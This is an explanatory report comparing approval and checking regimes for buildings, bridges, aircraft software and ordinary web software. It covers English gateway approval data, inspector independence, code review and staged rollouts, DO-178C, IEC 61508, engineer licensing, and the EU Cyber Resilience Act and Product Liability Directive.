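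The times did improve. The median for approving a new building fell from 43 weeks to 22 in the year to August 2026, as Fire Safety Matters' *Gateway 2 approvals continue to rise reports BSR* (2026) reports. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) for the 12 weeks to 1 November gives these figures for gateway 2:

| Kind of work | Decisions | Approved | Median time |
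|---|---|---|---|
| New blocks and conversions | 42 | 40 (95%) | 20 weeks |
| Repairs to unsafe outside walls | 122 | 113 (93%) | 32 weeks |
| Refurbishment inside existing blocks | 218 | 199 (91%) | 30 weeks |
| NHS healthcare buildings | 21 | 18 (86%) | 20 weeks |

The median for new buildings was still eight weeks over the limit. The approval rates look much higher than in the previous winter, when the regulator approved only 32% of applications, according to *Navigating Gateway Two* (2026) by NFRC, the roofing contractors' trade body. Part of the change probably comes from how the regulator counts.

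In the 12 weeks to 24 January 2026, the Building Safety Regulator made 698 decisions and approved 32% of them, or about 223. In the 12 weeks to 29 March it reported 284 decisions and a 67% approval rate, or about 190 approvals, according to its *Building control approval application data* (2026) for March. The rate doubled while the number of approvals fell. This would happen if the regulator had stopped counting invalid applications, which lack required documents and are returned without a judgment on the design. The Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals rise in Gateway 2 approvals* says the summer's 91% rate for new buildings left out invalid and withdrawn applications.

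The approval rate depends heavily on whether invalid applications are counted. Of the 39 applications that the Innovation Unit decided in the winter period, it ruled about 22 (56%) invalid, rejected about 7 (18%) and approved about 5 (13%). If only approvals and rejections count, the approval rate rises from 13% to 42%. The number of approvals is a safer guide. It reached 370 in the 12 weeks to 1 November, about two-thirds more than in the winter period.

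The November figures came too early to show the full effect of a rush of applications. A levy on new homes, meant to help pay for repairs to unsafe blocks, took effect on 1 October 2026. Builders submitted 17 applications in July, 34 in August, 64 in September and 6 in October.

Gateway 3 has a much shorter record. The regulator made 42 decisions there in the same 12 weeks, approving 31 applications and ruling 11 invalid, for reasons such as missing safety documents. None was for a new block that had passed gateway 2, because no such block had reached its final assessment. Nobody can say whether buildings that go through all the gateways have fewer defects until people have lived in them, because approval rates and waiting times measure only how applications are handled.

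### The builders' case and the regulator's reply

Builders and their clients complain mainly about time. Gayne, in the trade magazine *Building*, cites delays of up to a year for a process meant to take 12 weeks. *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee* (Specification Online, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the Lords committee welcomed the closer scrutiny but called the delays "unacceptable". The committee warned that they were raising leaseholders' costs and endangering the government's target of 1.5 million new homes. Insurers also pay more when a block needs rebuilding after damage, because a longer wait for approval means more lost rent and more spending on temporary homes, according to Simmons (2026), in *Gateway Two delays drive up costs and prolong insurance claims*.

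The complaint is strongest for repairs. Refusing to let work start on a new block keeps people out of a building that may be unsafe, but refusing to let repairs start on an occupied block with flammable cladding leaves residents living behind the cladding for longer. Loc (2026) reported in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* that the number of blocks officials were monitoring for possible cladding work rose 12% between January and October 2026, to 4,697.

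The committee also wanted clearer guidance from the regulator and proposed removing smaller works from the process, according to The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee* (2025). Internal refurbishments still made up 54% of gateway 2 decisions in the autumn of 2026, so the proposal could save staff a good deal of time.

White replied that the regulator could have moved faster by rejecting many applications much sooner, but did not want to. He attributes many of the problems to how the industry has done business over 40 or 50 years. The regulator says that well-prepared applications go through about 50% faster than poor ones. White also thinks that applicants learn. The regulator commented on or rejected 57% or 58% of schemes when gateway 1 was new, compared with about 17% by September 2025.

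Things other than Gateway 2 also hold up new homes. Of the homes that had passed it by November 2026, builders were working on 24,689 and had not yet started 24,833.

### Inspectors whom the builder chooses

Builders can still choose who inspects their work on most English buildings. The Building Act 1984 opened building control to private competition, and in 1986 the National House Building Council (NHBC), which sells warranties on new homes, became the first private approver. Others followed from 1997. In 2012 and 2013 the government removed several of the stages at which builders had to notify the council for inspection. An English house can therefore have fewer hold points than an American one.

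According to Hackitt's panel, the amount of inspection for common types of building varies across England, and there are concerns that it depends on pressure from clients rather than on risk or technical complexity. The panel heard of standard houses and extensions that inspectors saw only at completion, when structural defects were already hidden. On large sites, some inspectors look at a few homes and assume that the rest are similar. Private approvers cannot order a builder to stop. They have to hand the project back to the council, and the panel heard that some delay this to protect the commercial relationship.

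NHBC is the largest private approver, and its head of technical operations told a committee of the UK Parliament that its warranty covers about 70% of new homes in the UK. A firm that provides the warranty must pay for defects later, so it has a reason to find them during construction. The panel accepted this argument in principle but had also heard that firms use the warranty fee to subsidise cheap building control, and save money by combining the warranty and building control inspections.

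Some trades certify their own work. The panel thinks this works well for gas and electrical installers, whose schemes license and reassess them, but less well in some trades that gained the right later. Poor work can do harm if nobody else catches it. White told the Lords committee that one government energy scheme had left nearly 30,000 low-rise buildings with defective outside walls, which let in damp and in some cases blocked gas flues.

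The 2022 Act ended the choice of inspector for higher-risk buildings, where the regulator is now the building control authority. The panel recommended ending it everywhere in England, with new public bodies assigning an inspector to each project according to competence, capacity and risk. In its May 2026 response, *Building Control Independent Panel report*, the UK government accepted the panel's diagnosis but promised only further analysis and, where required, consultation. Scotland has never had this mix of public and private inspectors, and the Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) says the panel's concerns therefore do not apply there.

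Assigning inspectors would remove one conflict of interest but would not increase their number. The panel estimates a shortage of about 2,000 people. The regulator had about 4,200 on its register in 2025, so England has roughly two-thirds of the inspectors it needs, and 1,500 may retire by 2035.

The case for reform rests mostly on what inspectors, officials and residents told the inquiry and the panel. The panel found that current records do not reliably capture inspections or their results, so nobody can compare the detection rates of inspectors chosen by builders and inspectors assigned by the state.

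## How software is checked before release

A building department can stop a builder from pouring concrete, but in most industries no public body has to approve a program before people use it. The company that writes the program decides what to check, who checks it and when it is ready. Aircraft manufacturing and a few other industries work under much stricter rules, and the European Union has begun to regulate ordinary software.

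### One change to an online shop

Suppose an online shop decides to offer free delivery on orders over £50. A developer, or a coding agent working for one, makes the change in a separate copy of the program and adds some automated tests. One test confirms that an order of £49 is charged for delivery, and another that an order of £51 is not. The developer then asks the team to accept the change. On GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, the developer does this by opening a "pull request", a page that shows the added and removed lines and lets colleagues comment on them.

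The request starts the automatic checks, which programmers call continuous integration. A server builds the whole program and runs all its tests, including those for parts of the shop that the developer didn't change. Other tools search the code for common mistakes and check the outside components it uses against lists of known security flaws. If a test fails, the site can keep the change out of the team's shared copy.

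A colleague then reads the changed lines. Many teams require approval from at least one person besides the author, who often picks the reviewer. A good reviewer might ask what happens to an order of exactly £50, or whether the limit applies before or after a discount. The reviewer has the author's code, tests and explanation, much as the checking engineer at Fox's firm had the designer's calculation sheet. Hardly any team has a second developer write the same change without seeing the first version and then compares the two, although the checking firm for a large British bridge does its analysis this way.

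Once the team accepts the change, a tool packages the new version. At some companies it goes out automatically if every test passes, and at others a manager has to approve it. The shop might first send it to 1% of customers while a monitoring system tracks errors, speed and sales. If these get worse, someone restores the old version, often within minutes. Developers can also put the new rule behind a "feature flag", a switch that turns the rule off without another release.

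A staged rollout catches large faults much better than small ones. Suppose the shop takes 100,000 orders a day and 0.5% of them normally fail, for example because a connection drops. If the new version breaks one order in ten, about 105 of the 1,000 daily orders in the 1% group will fail instead of about 5, and staff will notice within hours. If it breaks one order in a thousand, about 6 will fail instead of 5, which staff could not distinguish from the chance variation of about 2 a day. After the full release, failures would rise from about 500 a day to 600. Staff could detect that rise because the chance variation would be only about 22, but by then all the shop's customers would be using the faulty version.

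Monitoring can also miss a fault that causes no error. If the shop wrongly gives some customers free delivery, their orders still go through.

Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one did. Customers the shop overcharged still need refunds, and nobody can recall a wrong email. Phone apps are harder to withdraw, because the company has to publish a corrected version and wait for people to install it. Apple and Google also review apps before listing them in their stores, so an outside organisation can stop a release. They look for breaches of store rules, such as those on privacy and payments, and don't normally see the source code.

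### Habit, contract and law

At a small company, nearly all of these checks are habit. A team that skips code review on a busy day breaks only its own rule. But contracts, auditors and sometimes laws require some of the steps.

The best-known contractual rules come from the card industry. A shop that handles card numbers itself must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the card companies impose through the contracts between shops and their banks. Version 4.0.1 requires a review of custom-written software for security flaws before release. A tool can do the review, but if people do it, the reviewer can't be the author, and management must approve the result. Every change to the live system needs a documented approval, a test of its effect on security and a procedure for undoing it. The largest shops, generally those with more than six million transactions a year with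 one card brand, also need a yearly assessment by a trained assessor, whom the shop hires or employs. Most smaller shops assess themselves with a questionnaire.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges face similar demands from their financial auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess the controls behind the company's accounts, and at larger companies the outside auditor must assess them too. The Act doesn't mention code review, but the accounts depend on programs, so auditors typically sample changes to those programs and ask for evidence that someone tested and approved each change and that its author could not release it alone.

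Large organisations often meet these demands with a change advisory board, a committee that considers proposed changes before anyone makes them, perhaps once a week. The idea comes from ITIL, guidance on running computer services that the British government began in the 1980s. No general law requires such a board. Its members usually look at a description of the change, the plan for releasing and undoing it, and any clash with other work, but they rarely read the code. The board often has only the team's own account of the change, whereas the approval authority for a British bridge has a certificate from an independent checker. A large survey of software teams found no link between such outside approval and fewer failures.

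In a few industries the law sets rules for changes to business software. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their computer systems, though the firms still decide how closely anyone reads the code.

### Aircraft software

An aircraft maker must satisfy a public authority about its software before the aircraft can carry passengers. Makers usually do this by following DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance in *AC 20-115D*, so a maker could propose another method, though few do.

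The maker first works out what would happen to the aircraft if a piece of software failed. The answer puts the software at one of five levels, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. An objective is a specific thing to establish, such as that the source code does what the detailed requirements call for. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, gives these numbers:

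| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew that can't cope reliably | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, perhaps with injuries | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew or some inconvenience | 26 | 5 |
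| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Some other published counts of the independent objectives, meaning those that need a second person, are three lower at each level from A to D. By either count, levels A and B have almost the same total number of objectives and differ more in how many are independent.

*What is DO-178C*, a guide from Ansys, which sells engineering software, defines verification "with independence" as verification by someone who did not produce the item. That person can work for the same company, even in the same team. By this measure, the aircraft software whose failure would be most dangerous needs a less independent checker than a category 3 bridge. But the aircraft checker has much more to check, and in smaller steps.

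Developers write high-level requirements for the software based on what the aircraft system needs. They then produce detailed requirements, source code, and finally the program that runs on the aircraft's computer. At levels A to C, reviewers check each step against the one before it. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must lead to code and to tests. Developers must justify or remove any code that no requirement explains. Tracing can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought to write, which is the same gap that Fox saw in bridge checking.

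Engineers write the tests from the requirements, and a tool then measures how much of the code the tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

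For example, suppose a program should allow reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, if the pilot has selected it and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is carrying weight. The programmer mistakenly writes "and" for "or", so the program demands both signs that the plane has landed. With three conditions there are 2³ = 8 combinations. Four of them are enough for MC/DC:

| Pilot has selected it | Wheels spinning | Weight on gear | Correct result | Faulty program |
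|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Allow | Refuse |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allow | Refuse |

The first two rows differ only in the pilot's choice, the first and third only in the wheels, and the last two only in the weight. The faulty program gives the wrong answer in two of the four tests. A level C team could run every statement with a single test in which all three conditions were true, and a level B team could add one in which all three were false. The faulty program would pass both of these tests. In general, a decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

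Rapita's table also gives a maximum failure rate for each level, which at level A is one in a billion per hour of flight. This target applies to the aircraft system as a whole. DO-178C has no method for calculating how often a program will fail, and meeting all 71 objectives doesn't prove any particular rate. A bridge designer can compute a margin between strength and load, but a software developer can only show that people did the prescribed work and found no remaining error that matters.

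The FAA authorises engineers, many of them employed by the aircraft makers, to approve technical data on its behalf. Its circular also allows for cases in which the FAA chooses not to be involved in overseeing the software work. The maker still cannot lift the hold point, because the FAA has to certify the aircraft.

When developers change certified software, they analyse which parts the change could affect, repeat the reviews and tests for those parts, and obtain approval again. An airline may wait months for one new version, whereas an online shop may change its program several times in one morning.

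### Independent assessors in other industries

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Regulators and customers often expect companies to follow it, although it is not itself a law. It has four safety integrity levels. A rarely used shutdown function should fail less than once in every ten times it is needed at level 1, and less than once in every 10,000 times at level 4.

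A separate assessor judges whether the system is safe enough, and the assessment has to take place before the hazards are present, as Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* explains. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, also reproduces the standard's table of who may assess:

| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | An independent person |
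| 2 | An independent person, or an independent department where the case calls for it |
| 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation where the case calls for it |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

The stricter choice at levels 2 and 3 suits a complex or novel design, or a team with little experience of similar designs. The UK bridge categories similarly call for a more independent checker when a design is unusual.

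However, "independent organisation" is a weaker requirement here than it is for a category 3 bridge. *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, an article by Omron, another Japanese manufacturer, quotes a note in the standard that lets a company use its own staff if they belong to a unit with separate management and resources. IEC 61511, the version for process industries, is looser still because, according to the Swiss-Swedish engineering company ABB, it doesn't tie the assessor's independence to the safety integrity level or the consequences of failure. ABB advises firms to decide at the start which of the two standards they will follow. Under either standard, the assessor mostly examines the developers' evidence and does not repeat the design.

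Carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and has four levels from A to D. At level D, which covers the most serious hazards, the assessor must be independent of the department that develops the product, with separate management, resources and authority over its release. The assessor can still work for the carmaker.

NASA also funds its checkers separately from the projects they check. It runs an Independent Verification and Validation programme in Fairmont, West Virginia, for its most important missions. The analysts there choose what to examine, use their own methods, and get their budget from NASA's safety office, so a project manager cannot end an unwelcome investigation by cutting its funds. They concentrate on the riskiest parts of the software and do not rewrite it. This arrangement resembles the traditional German one for buildings.

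### Licences for software engineers

None of these standards requires the people who write or check software to hold a professional licence. In the United States, by contrast, a licensed professional engineer takes responsibility for the design of a public bridge. A candidate usually has to earn an engineering degree, pass a general exam, gain about four years of experience and pass a second exam in one branch of engineering. State boards issue the licences, and NCEES, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, provides most of the exams.

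Texas recognised software engineering as a branch in 1998. According to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*, ten state boards later wrote in support of a national exam, and NCEES agreed to develop one. The Texas board worked on it with the IEEE and the National Society of Professional Engineers.

NCEES first offered its software engineering PE exam in 2013. NSPE, the professional engineers' society that had helped to create the exam, wrote in *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) that it had "struggled to reach an audience". When NCEES announced the exam's end, it had held five sittings for a total of 81 candidates, and only 19 people had registered for April 2018. Its policy calls for a review when an exam attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. The last sitting took place in April 2019.

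Too few people tried licensing for these numbers to show much about whether it improves software, but they suggest that programmers had little reason to want a licence. Employers seldom asked for one, and many state laws exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so even an engineer who designs car brakes may not need one.

Computer scientists disagreed about licensing well before the exam began. David Parnas, who held an engineering licence in Ontario, argued for it in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2002. Canadian law already reserved engineering work that affects life, health or property for licensed engineers, and Parnas saw no reason to exempt such work when it produced software. He reasoned that the public cannot easily judge who is competent, and that a licence would guarantee a minimum education and give its holder a duty to the public as well as to an employer.

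John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who both worked on software for dangerous systems, expressed doubts about licensing in the same issue. They pointed out that the general exam covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers study or use. They also doubted that the field had an agreed body of methods that reliably produced safe software. Without such methods, someone could pass an exam and still be unable to build a safe system, and the licence might give the public false confidence. The ACM, the main American computing society, had withdrawn from work towards licensing in 2000 for much the same reasons.

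The main disagreement is over whether software has enough settled knowledge to base an exam on. Every structural engineer accepts that the peak moment in a simple beam is wL²/8, so an examiner can test it and a checker can repeat it. Parnas believed that programming had a comparable core in mathematics and design principles. Knight and Leveson thought that an exam on the available knowledge would not protect anyone. Lawmakers have since shown little support for Parnas's side, and in 2023 the Canadian province of Alberta changed its law to let people call themselves software engineers without a licence.

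### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union regulates the product and its maker rather than the programmer. Its Cyber Resilience Act became law in December 2024 and sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Products must come without known exploitable flaws and with a secure default setup. Makers must test their products' security regularly and provide security updates.

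Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required companies to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, under the timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Products already on the market by then must meet the security requirements only if their makers substantially modify them later, but the reporting duty covers them either way.

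The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, sorts products into groups according to who must assess them:

| Group | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products | Most apps and programs | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems, home routers, smart door locks | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards or holds a suitable European certificate; otherwise an outside assessor |
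| Important, class II | Firewalls; hypervisors, which let several operating systems share a computer | An outside assessor, or a European certification scheme |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A European certification scheme where the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

Makers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, can assess their own class I and class II products if they publish the technical documentation.

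Most programs will therefore get no outside check. The manufacturer assesses its own product, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. This is like the lowest supervision level in EN 1990.

Class I makers can assess their own products only if the recognised standards exist in time. The first European standard to support the Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Makers can rely on a standard for self-assessment only after the EU lists it in its Official Journal. The Commission expects more standards by 30 October 2027, six weeks before the full Act applies. If the browser standard is late, browser makers will need outside assessors, which EU countries are still authorising.

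The manufacturer chooses its assessor, much as an English builder can choose who inspects a house. The Act has two safeguards against the conflicts that the Grenfell inquiry described. The assessor may not offer consultancy on the kind of products it assesses, and the manufacturer must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another assessor, which makes it harder to shop around for leniency.

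The assessor's work depends on which procedure the manufacturer chooses. In a type examination, the assessor studies the technical documents, examines samples of critical parts and carries out tests. The manufacturer must then get further approval for any change that could affect compliance. The other main procedure is approval of the manufacturer's quality system. The assessor judges how the manufacturer designs and tests its products, then monitors the system, and the manufacturer declares on its own responsibility that each product complies.

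The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers only security, so a secure payroll app that miscalculates pay could comply with it. Many web services also fall outside the Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, the Commission's guidance of July 2026 interprets the Act as covering an app that people install on a phone, but not a website that they reach only through a browser, unless the website supports a product's functions.

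### Who pays for the damage

The EU's new liability rules cover those websites. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes software a product whether people install it or use it over a network. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A maker cannot avoid this liability with an "as is" clause in its licence.

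The directive covers only some of the harm that software can cause. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. They cannot claim under it for a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy, although other laws may help them. For example, if a fault in a budgeting app deletes family photos, its maker may have to pay for recovering them, but the directive gives no claim if the fault makes a user miss a mortgage payment. The directive also excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

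Claimants often struggle to show what went wrong inside a program. A court can therefore order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company fails to do so. It can also presume a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage, so a company that neglects the Cyber Resilience Act could find it harder to defend itself. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

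Liability also continues after the sale. In general, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The manufacturer can normally still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but a few countries restrict that defence.

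The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction moved one day earlier than in the original text (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Each country has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December. When Reed Smith surveyed them in late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's new rules take effect on 9 December and cover apps, software and AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, ifun.de, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot sue a private company on the directive alone and has to rely on the older national law.

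### A bridge, a house, an aircraft program and a web service

The table below covers a British bridge, an American house, level A aircraft software and a web service that people in the EU use through a browser. American towns are usually immune from claims over defects their inspectors missed, so the house buyer's claim is mainly against the builder.

| | Category 3 bridge | House | Aircraft software, level A | Typical web service |
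|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | A separate firm checks the design; a works examiner checks construction | A plans examiner and a building inspector | Engineers who did not produce the item, often from the same company | A colleague or an AI agent, plus automated tests |
| Who appoints the checker? | The designer proposes the firm and the authority must agree | The town or county | The developer | The team, often the author |
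| Is the work redone or read? | Redone, without the designer's calculations | Drawings read against the code; visible work examined on site | Read at every step and tested in detail | Read, sometimes briefly, and tested |
| Who can stop it? | The technical approval authority | The building official | The aviation authority | The team or its managers |
| Who signs by name? | Two people from each firm, then the contractor and the works examiner | The building official, on the certificate of occupancy | Engineers whom the authority employs or authorises | Nobody; the system records which account approved the change |
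| What happens after a change? | The designer adds to the approval in principle and the parties revise the certificates | The builder submits revised drawings | The developer repeats the affected checks and gets a new approval | The new version goes through the team's own steps, often the same day |
| Who is liable? | The designer and checker for their analysis, the contractor for the work | Mainly the builder | The aircraft maker, and sometimes its suppliers | The provider, within the limits of its contract; under the new EU rules also for injury, damaged property and lost private data |

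## Differences between structures and programs that change what a check can do

Large bridges and web services are checked differently partly because structures and programs differ. Critics of the comparison argue that a programmer who copied the bridge engineer's procedure would guard against some problems that software doesn't have and miss some real ones. Their arguments concern construction, safety margins, the ease of undoing a mistake, attackers and unfamiliar designs, and testing.

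### Seventeen people who had done both jobs

In *Are We Really Engineers?*, the programmer Hillel Wayne noticed that none of the writers arguing over whether software development is engineering had ever worked as a traditional engineer. Wayne interviewed 17 people who had moved to software from an older branch of engineering and had worked professionally for at least a year in each. They had spent between 18 months and more than 15 years in the older branch. The interviews lasted between half an hour and two hours each, about 24 hours in all.

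Fifteen of the 17 considered software engineering to be real engineering. Many added that a lot of people who write software aren't doing engineering, much as an electrician isn't an electrical engineer.

Wayne did not choose the 17 at random. One was an acquaintance from Twitter, and another had contacted Wayne. All of them had moved into software, so the group leaves out engineers who were happy to stay in their original field and those who tried programming and went back. Only four came from civil engineering: one had done conventional civil work, one had designed mines and two had worked on oil rigs. None came from aerospace or nuclear engineering, and nobody counted errors in either field. Their accounts can disprove a claim that something never happens in traditional engineering, but they can't show how often it happens.

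### Source code as the design

Jack Reeves (1992), in *What Is Software Design?*, argued that people misplace the line between designing software and building it. Engineers have finished a design when their documents are complete enough for a separate team to build from. Reeves concluded that source code is the only document a software project produces that meets this standard. The compiler then builds the program at almost no cost.

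This explains why programmers, as Reeves observed, are likely to revise or rewrite even the smallest piece of code during testing. Such rework would look like incompetence in a construction worker, and no factory would tolerate redoing more than 100% of its work, but people expect a designer to go through several versions.

If Reeves is right, there is almost nothing in software for a site inspector to check. The inspector of a house looks for places where the crew departed from the plans, such as a footing trench dug too narrow. Compilers make that kind of mistake so rarely that few programmers ever look for it. Code review is therefore a check of the design, like the one a second firm makes on a large bridge. This answers the criticism that nobody inspects software on site, but it makes the lack of independent review more serious, because a category 3 bridge gets its most independent check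 at the design stage, where ordinary software is read by one colleague.

Thirteen years later, Reeves (2005), in *What Is Software Design*, wrote that he had not changed his mind and had expected some industry expert to try to rebut him. In Wayne's *We Are Not Special*, Nick Coghlan, who had made Boeing's separate systems work together, saw code as design as the fundamental difference between his two jobs, but some of the other engineers come close to rebutting Reeves. One who had worked on computer chips said that job had been all design too, because a factory made the chips. Mechanical engineers told Wayne that building a thing changes its design, since parts come out slightly wrong and somebody has to adjust the drawings. Reeves's point is therefore better at distinguishing software from bridges than from engineering in general.

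Software also has something like a construction stage after the compiler finishes. Somebody installs the program on the company's servers, connects it to databases and chooses its settings. A wrong setting can make a program fail even if its code is correct, and a reviewer who reads only the code won't see it.

### Safety factors and single characters

Small mistakes in a bridge usually have small effects. The peak moment in the simple beam was wL²/8, so underestimating the load by 1% makes the calculated moment 1% too low. Underestimating the span by 1% makes it about 2% too low, because the span is squared. The safety factor easily absorbs either error. Results also carry over from one load to another, so a beam that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 30-tonne lorry in the same position.

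Programs lack this continuity. If the developer at the online shop types "<" instead of ">", that one character reverses the rule, so orders under £50 get free delivery and customers pay for delivery on larger ones. Correct results at £49 and £51 also don't guarantee a correct result at £50, and developers can't apply a safety factor such as 1.8 to a program's correctness.

Engineers can generally ignore a 2% difference between two firms' models of a bridge, and a rough hand calculation often exposes a gross error. A code reviewer has no equivalent rough calculation and can't judge from the size of a mistake in the code how much harm it will do.

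But structures can fail suddenly too, as the box girder bridges did when their plates buckled. Vanderburg adds the case of Leon Moisseiff, who developed the most advanced mathematical theory of suspension bridges of his day and designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State as a showpiece for it. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour made the deck twist until it broke up. The bridge had a margin against the loads in Moisseiff's calculations, but these left out the way wind could set the deck moving, and a safety factor only protects against larger amounts of the loads that somebody has considered.

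Engineers use safety factors partly because materials and manufactured parts vary, a reason that doesn't apply to programs. Steel and concrete differ from batch to batch. Wayne gives the example of a resistor marked 5,600 ohms, whose real value may be anywhere from 5,320 to 5,880, so an engineer has to measure it to find out. A function that sorts a list will do so every time, and it doesn't wear out.

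Programmers also have safety margins. They can divide a system so that the rest keeps running when one part fails, or restart a program that has crashed. The software writer Martin Fowler points out in *Fragments* (2026) that even when programmers can't fix a bug, they can usually disable the component that contains it. However, a spare copy of a program adds less safety than a spare cable adds to a bridge, because the copy contains the same mistake and will fail on the same input.

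### Undoing a mistake

Several of Wayne's interviewees said that every adjustment in their old jobs cost money, for example $5,000. One team on an oil rig found that a conveyor was a couple of inches too tall for its room, which had four more floors above it. They cut a hole in the ceiling and put a box around it on the next floor so that nobody would trip. Anyone who alters the rig has to work around that box, whereas a programmer can go back and remove a makeshift repair.

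Software teams can therefore sometimes use a staged rollout instead of a hold point. A building official delays the concrete pour because a mistake would be expensive to reach once the concrete is in place. If a software team can withdraw a bad release in minutes, waiting for permission may do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Addy Osmani (2026) bases the choice on the cost of checking work that nobody has read and the cost of undoing a failure that the checks miss.

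A staged rollout protects people only when the harm shows early and someone can repair it. Suppose a release reaches 1% of a shop's customers, and that group places 1,000 orders a day. The release breaks one order in ten. If staff notice after three hours, about 12 customers have lost an order, and the shop can apologise and send the goods. Now suppose the program calculates drug doses in hospitals, with 1,000 patients a day in the trial group and the same error rate. After three hours, about 12 patients have had a wrong dose. If the injuries take a month to show, about 3,000 have. The hospitals can withdraw the program as quickly as the shop can, but that does not undo the injuries.

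The programmer Mark Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, sorts errors in much the same way. A company can compensate a customer for a miscalculated discount, but it can't recover the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft whose loss cost $327.6 million, or take back a fatal dose of radiation. Leaked medical records are also a permanent harm, even if the leak lasted five minutes and reached 1% of users.

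A check of software also goes out of date sooner, because software is so easy to change. The checking firm's analysis of a bridge can stay valid for decades if nobody alters the structure or its loads. A reviewer's approval covers one version of a program, and the shop may release another that afternoon. Reeves describes a project on which programmers discovered late that two parts of the program depended on each other's timing. They patched one part until every new fix was likely to break an older one. A reviewer who saw only the changed lines could have approved every patch.

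Some construction is less fixed than programmers suppose. In Austrian tunnelling, the crew digs in short stages and adapts the supports to the way the ground behaves, so nobody can approve every detail in advance. Wayne uses this method as a counterexample to the idea that only programmers work in small steps and respond to what they find. Unlike programmers, though, a tunnel crew can't undo a faulty stage by restoring an earlier version.

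### Attackers and unfamiliar designs

Fox's engineers could ignore combinations of loads that never occur, but a programmer can't safely ignore a combination of inputs just because ordinary users would never produce it. An attacker may produce it on purpose.

Suppose one order in a billion contains unusual text in the address field that lets the sender read other customers' details. At 100,000 orders a day, ordinary customers would trigger the fault about once in 27 years, so a staged rollout or monitoring would probably miss it. But an attacker who works out the text can trigger it with every order. A reviewer therefore has to consider what a hostile person could do as well as what customers normally do. New methods of attack can make a program unsafe even if nobody has changed it.

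Wayne accepts that mechanical and electrical engineers don't have the same security concerns as software engineers, but says every field has its own hazards. Civil engineers have to deal with the weather more than most other engineers do. The older fields have attackers too. Mat, who designed mines before he wrote software, told Wayne that his personal blog had better security than some $100 million mining projects.

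Critics also contrast the standard parts of traditional engineering with the improvised parts of software. Coding Horror's *Bridges, Software Engineering, and God* quotes a claim that engineers specify the components of bridges and dams extremely well, while programmers can't make true "black boxes", parts that people can use without knowing what is inside. A builder who looks up a joist in a table is using a black box in this sense.

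A database is the nearest thing in software, since thousands of other programs may depend on it working as documented. Jepsen, a company that tests databases against their makers' claims, examined ParticleDB together with its maker, Orkes. They found 96 issues, including one in which text could turn into small whole numbers, and Orkes had resolved most of them by the end. The number comes from one product whose maker cooperated, so it can't stand for databases in general, but it shows that an outside checker can find many faults in a component that its users would treat as finished.

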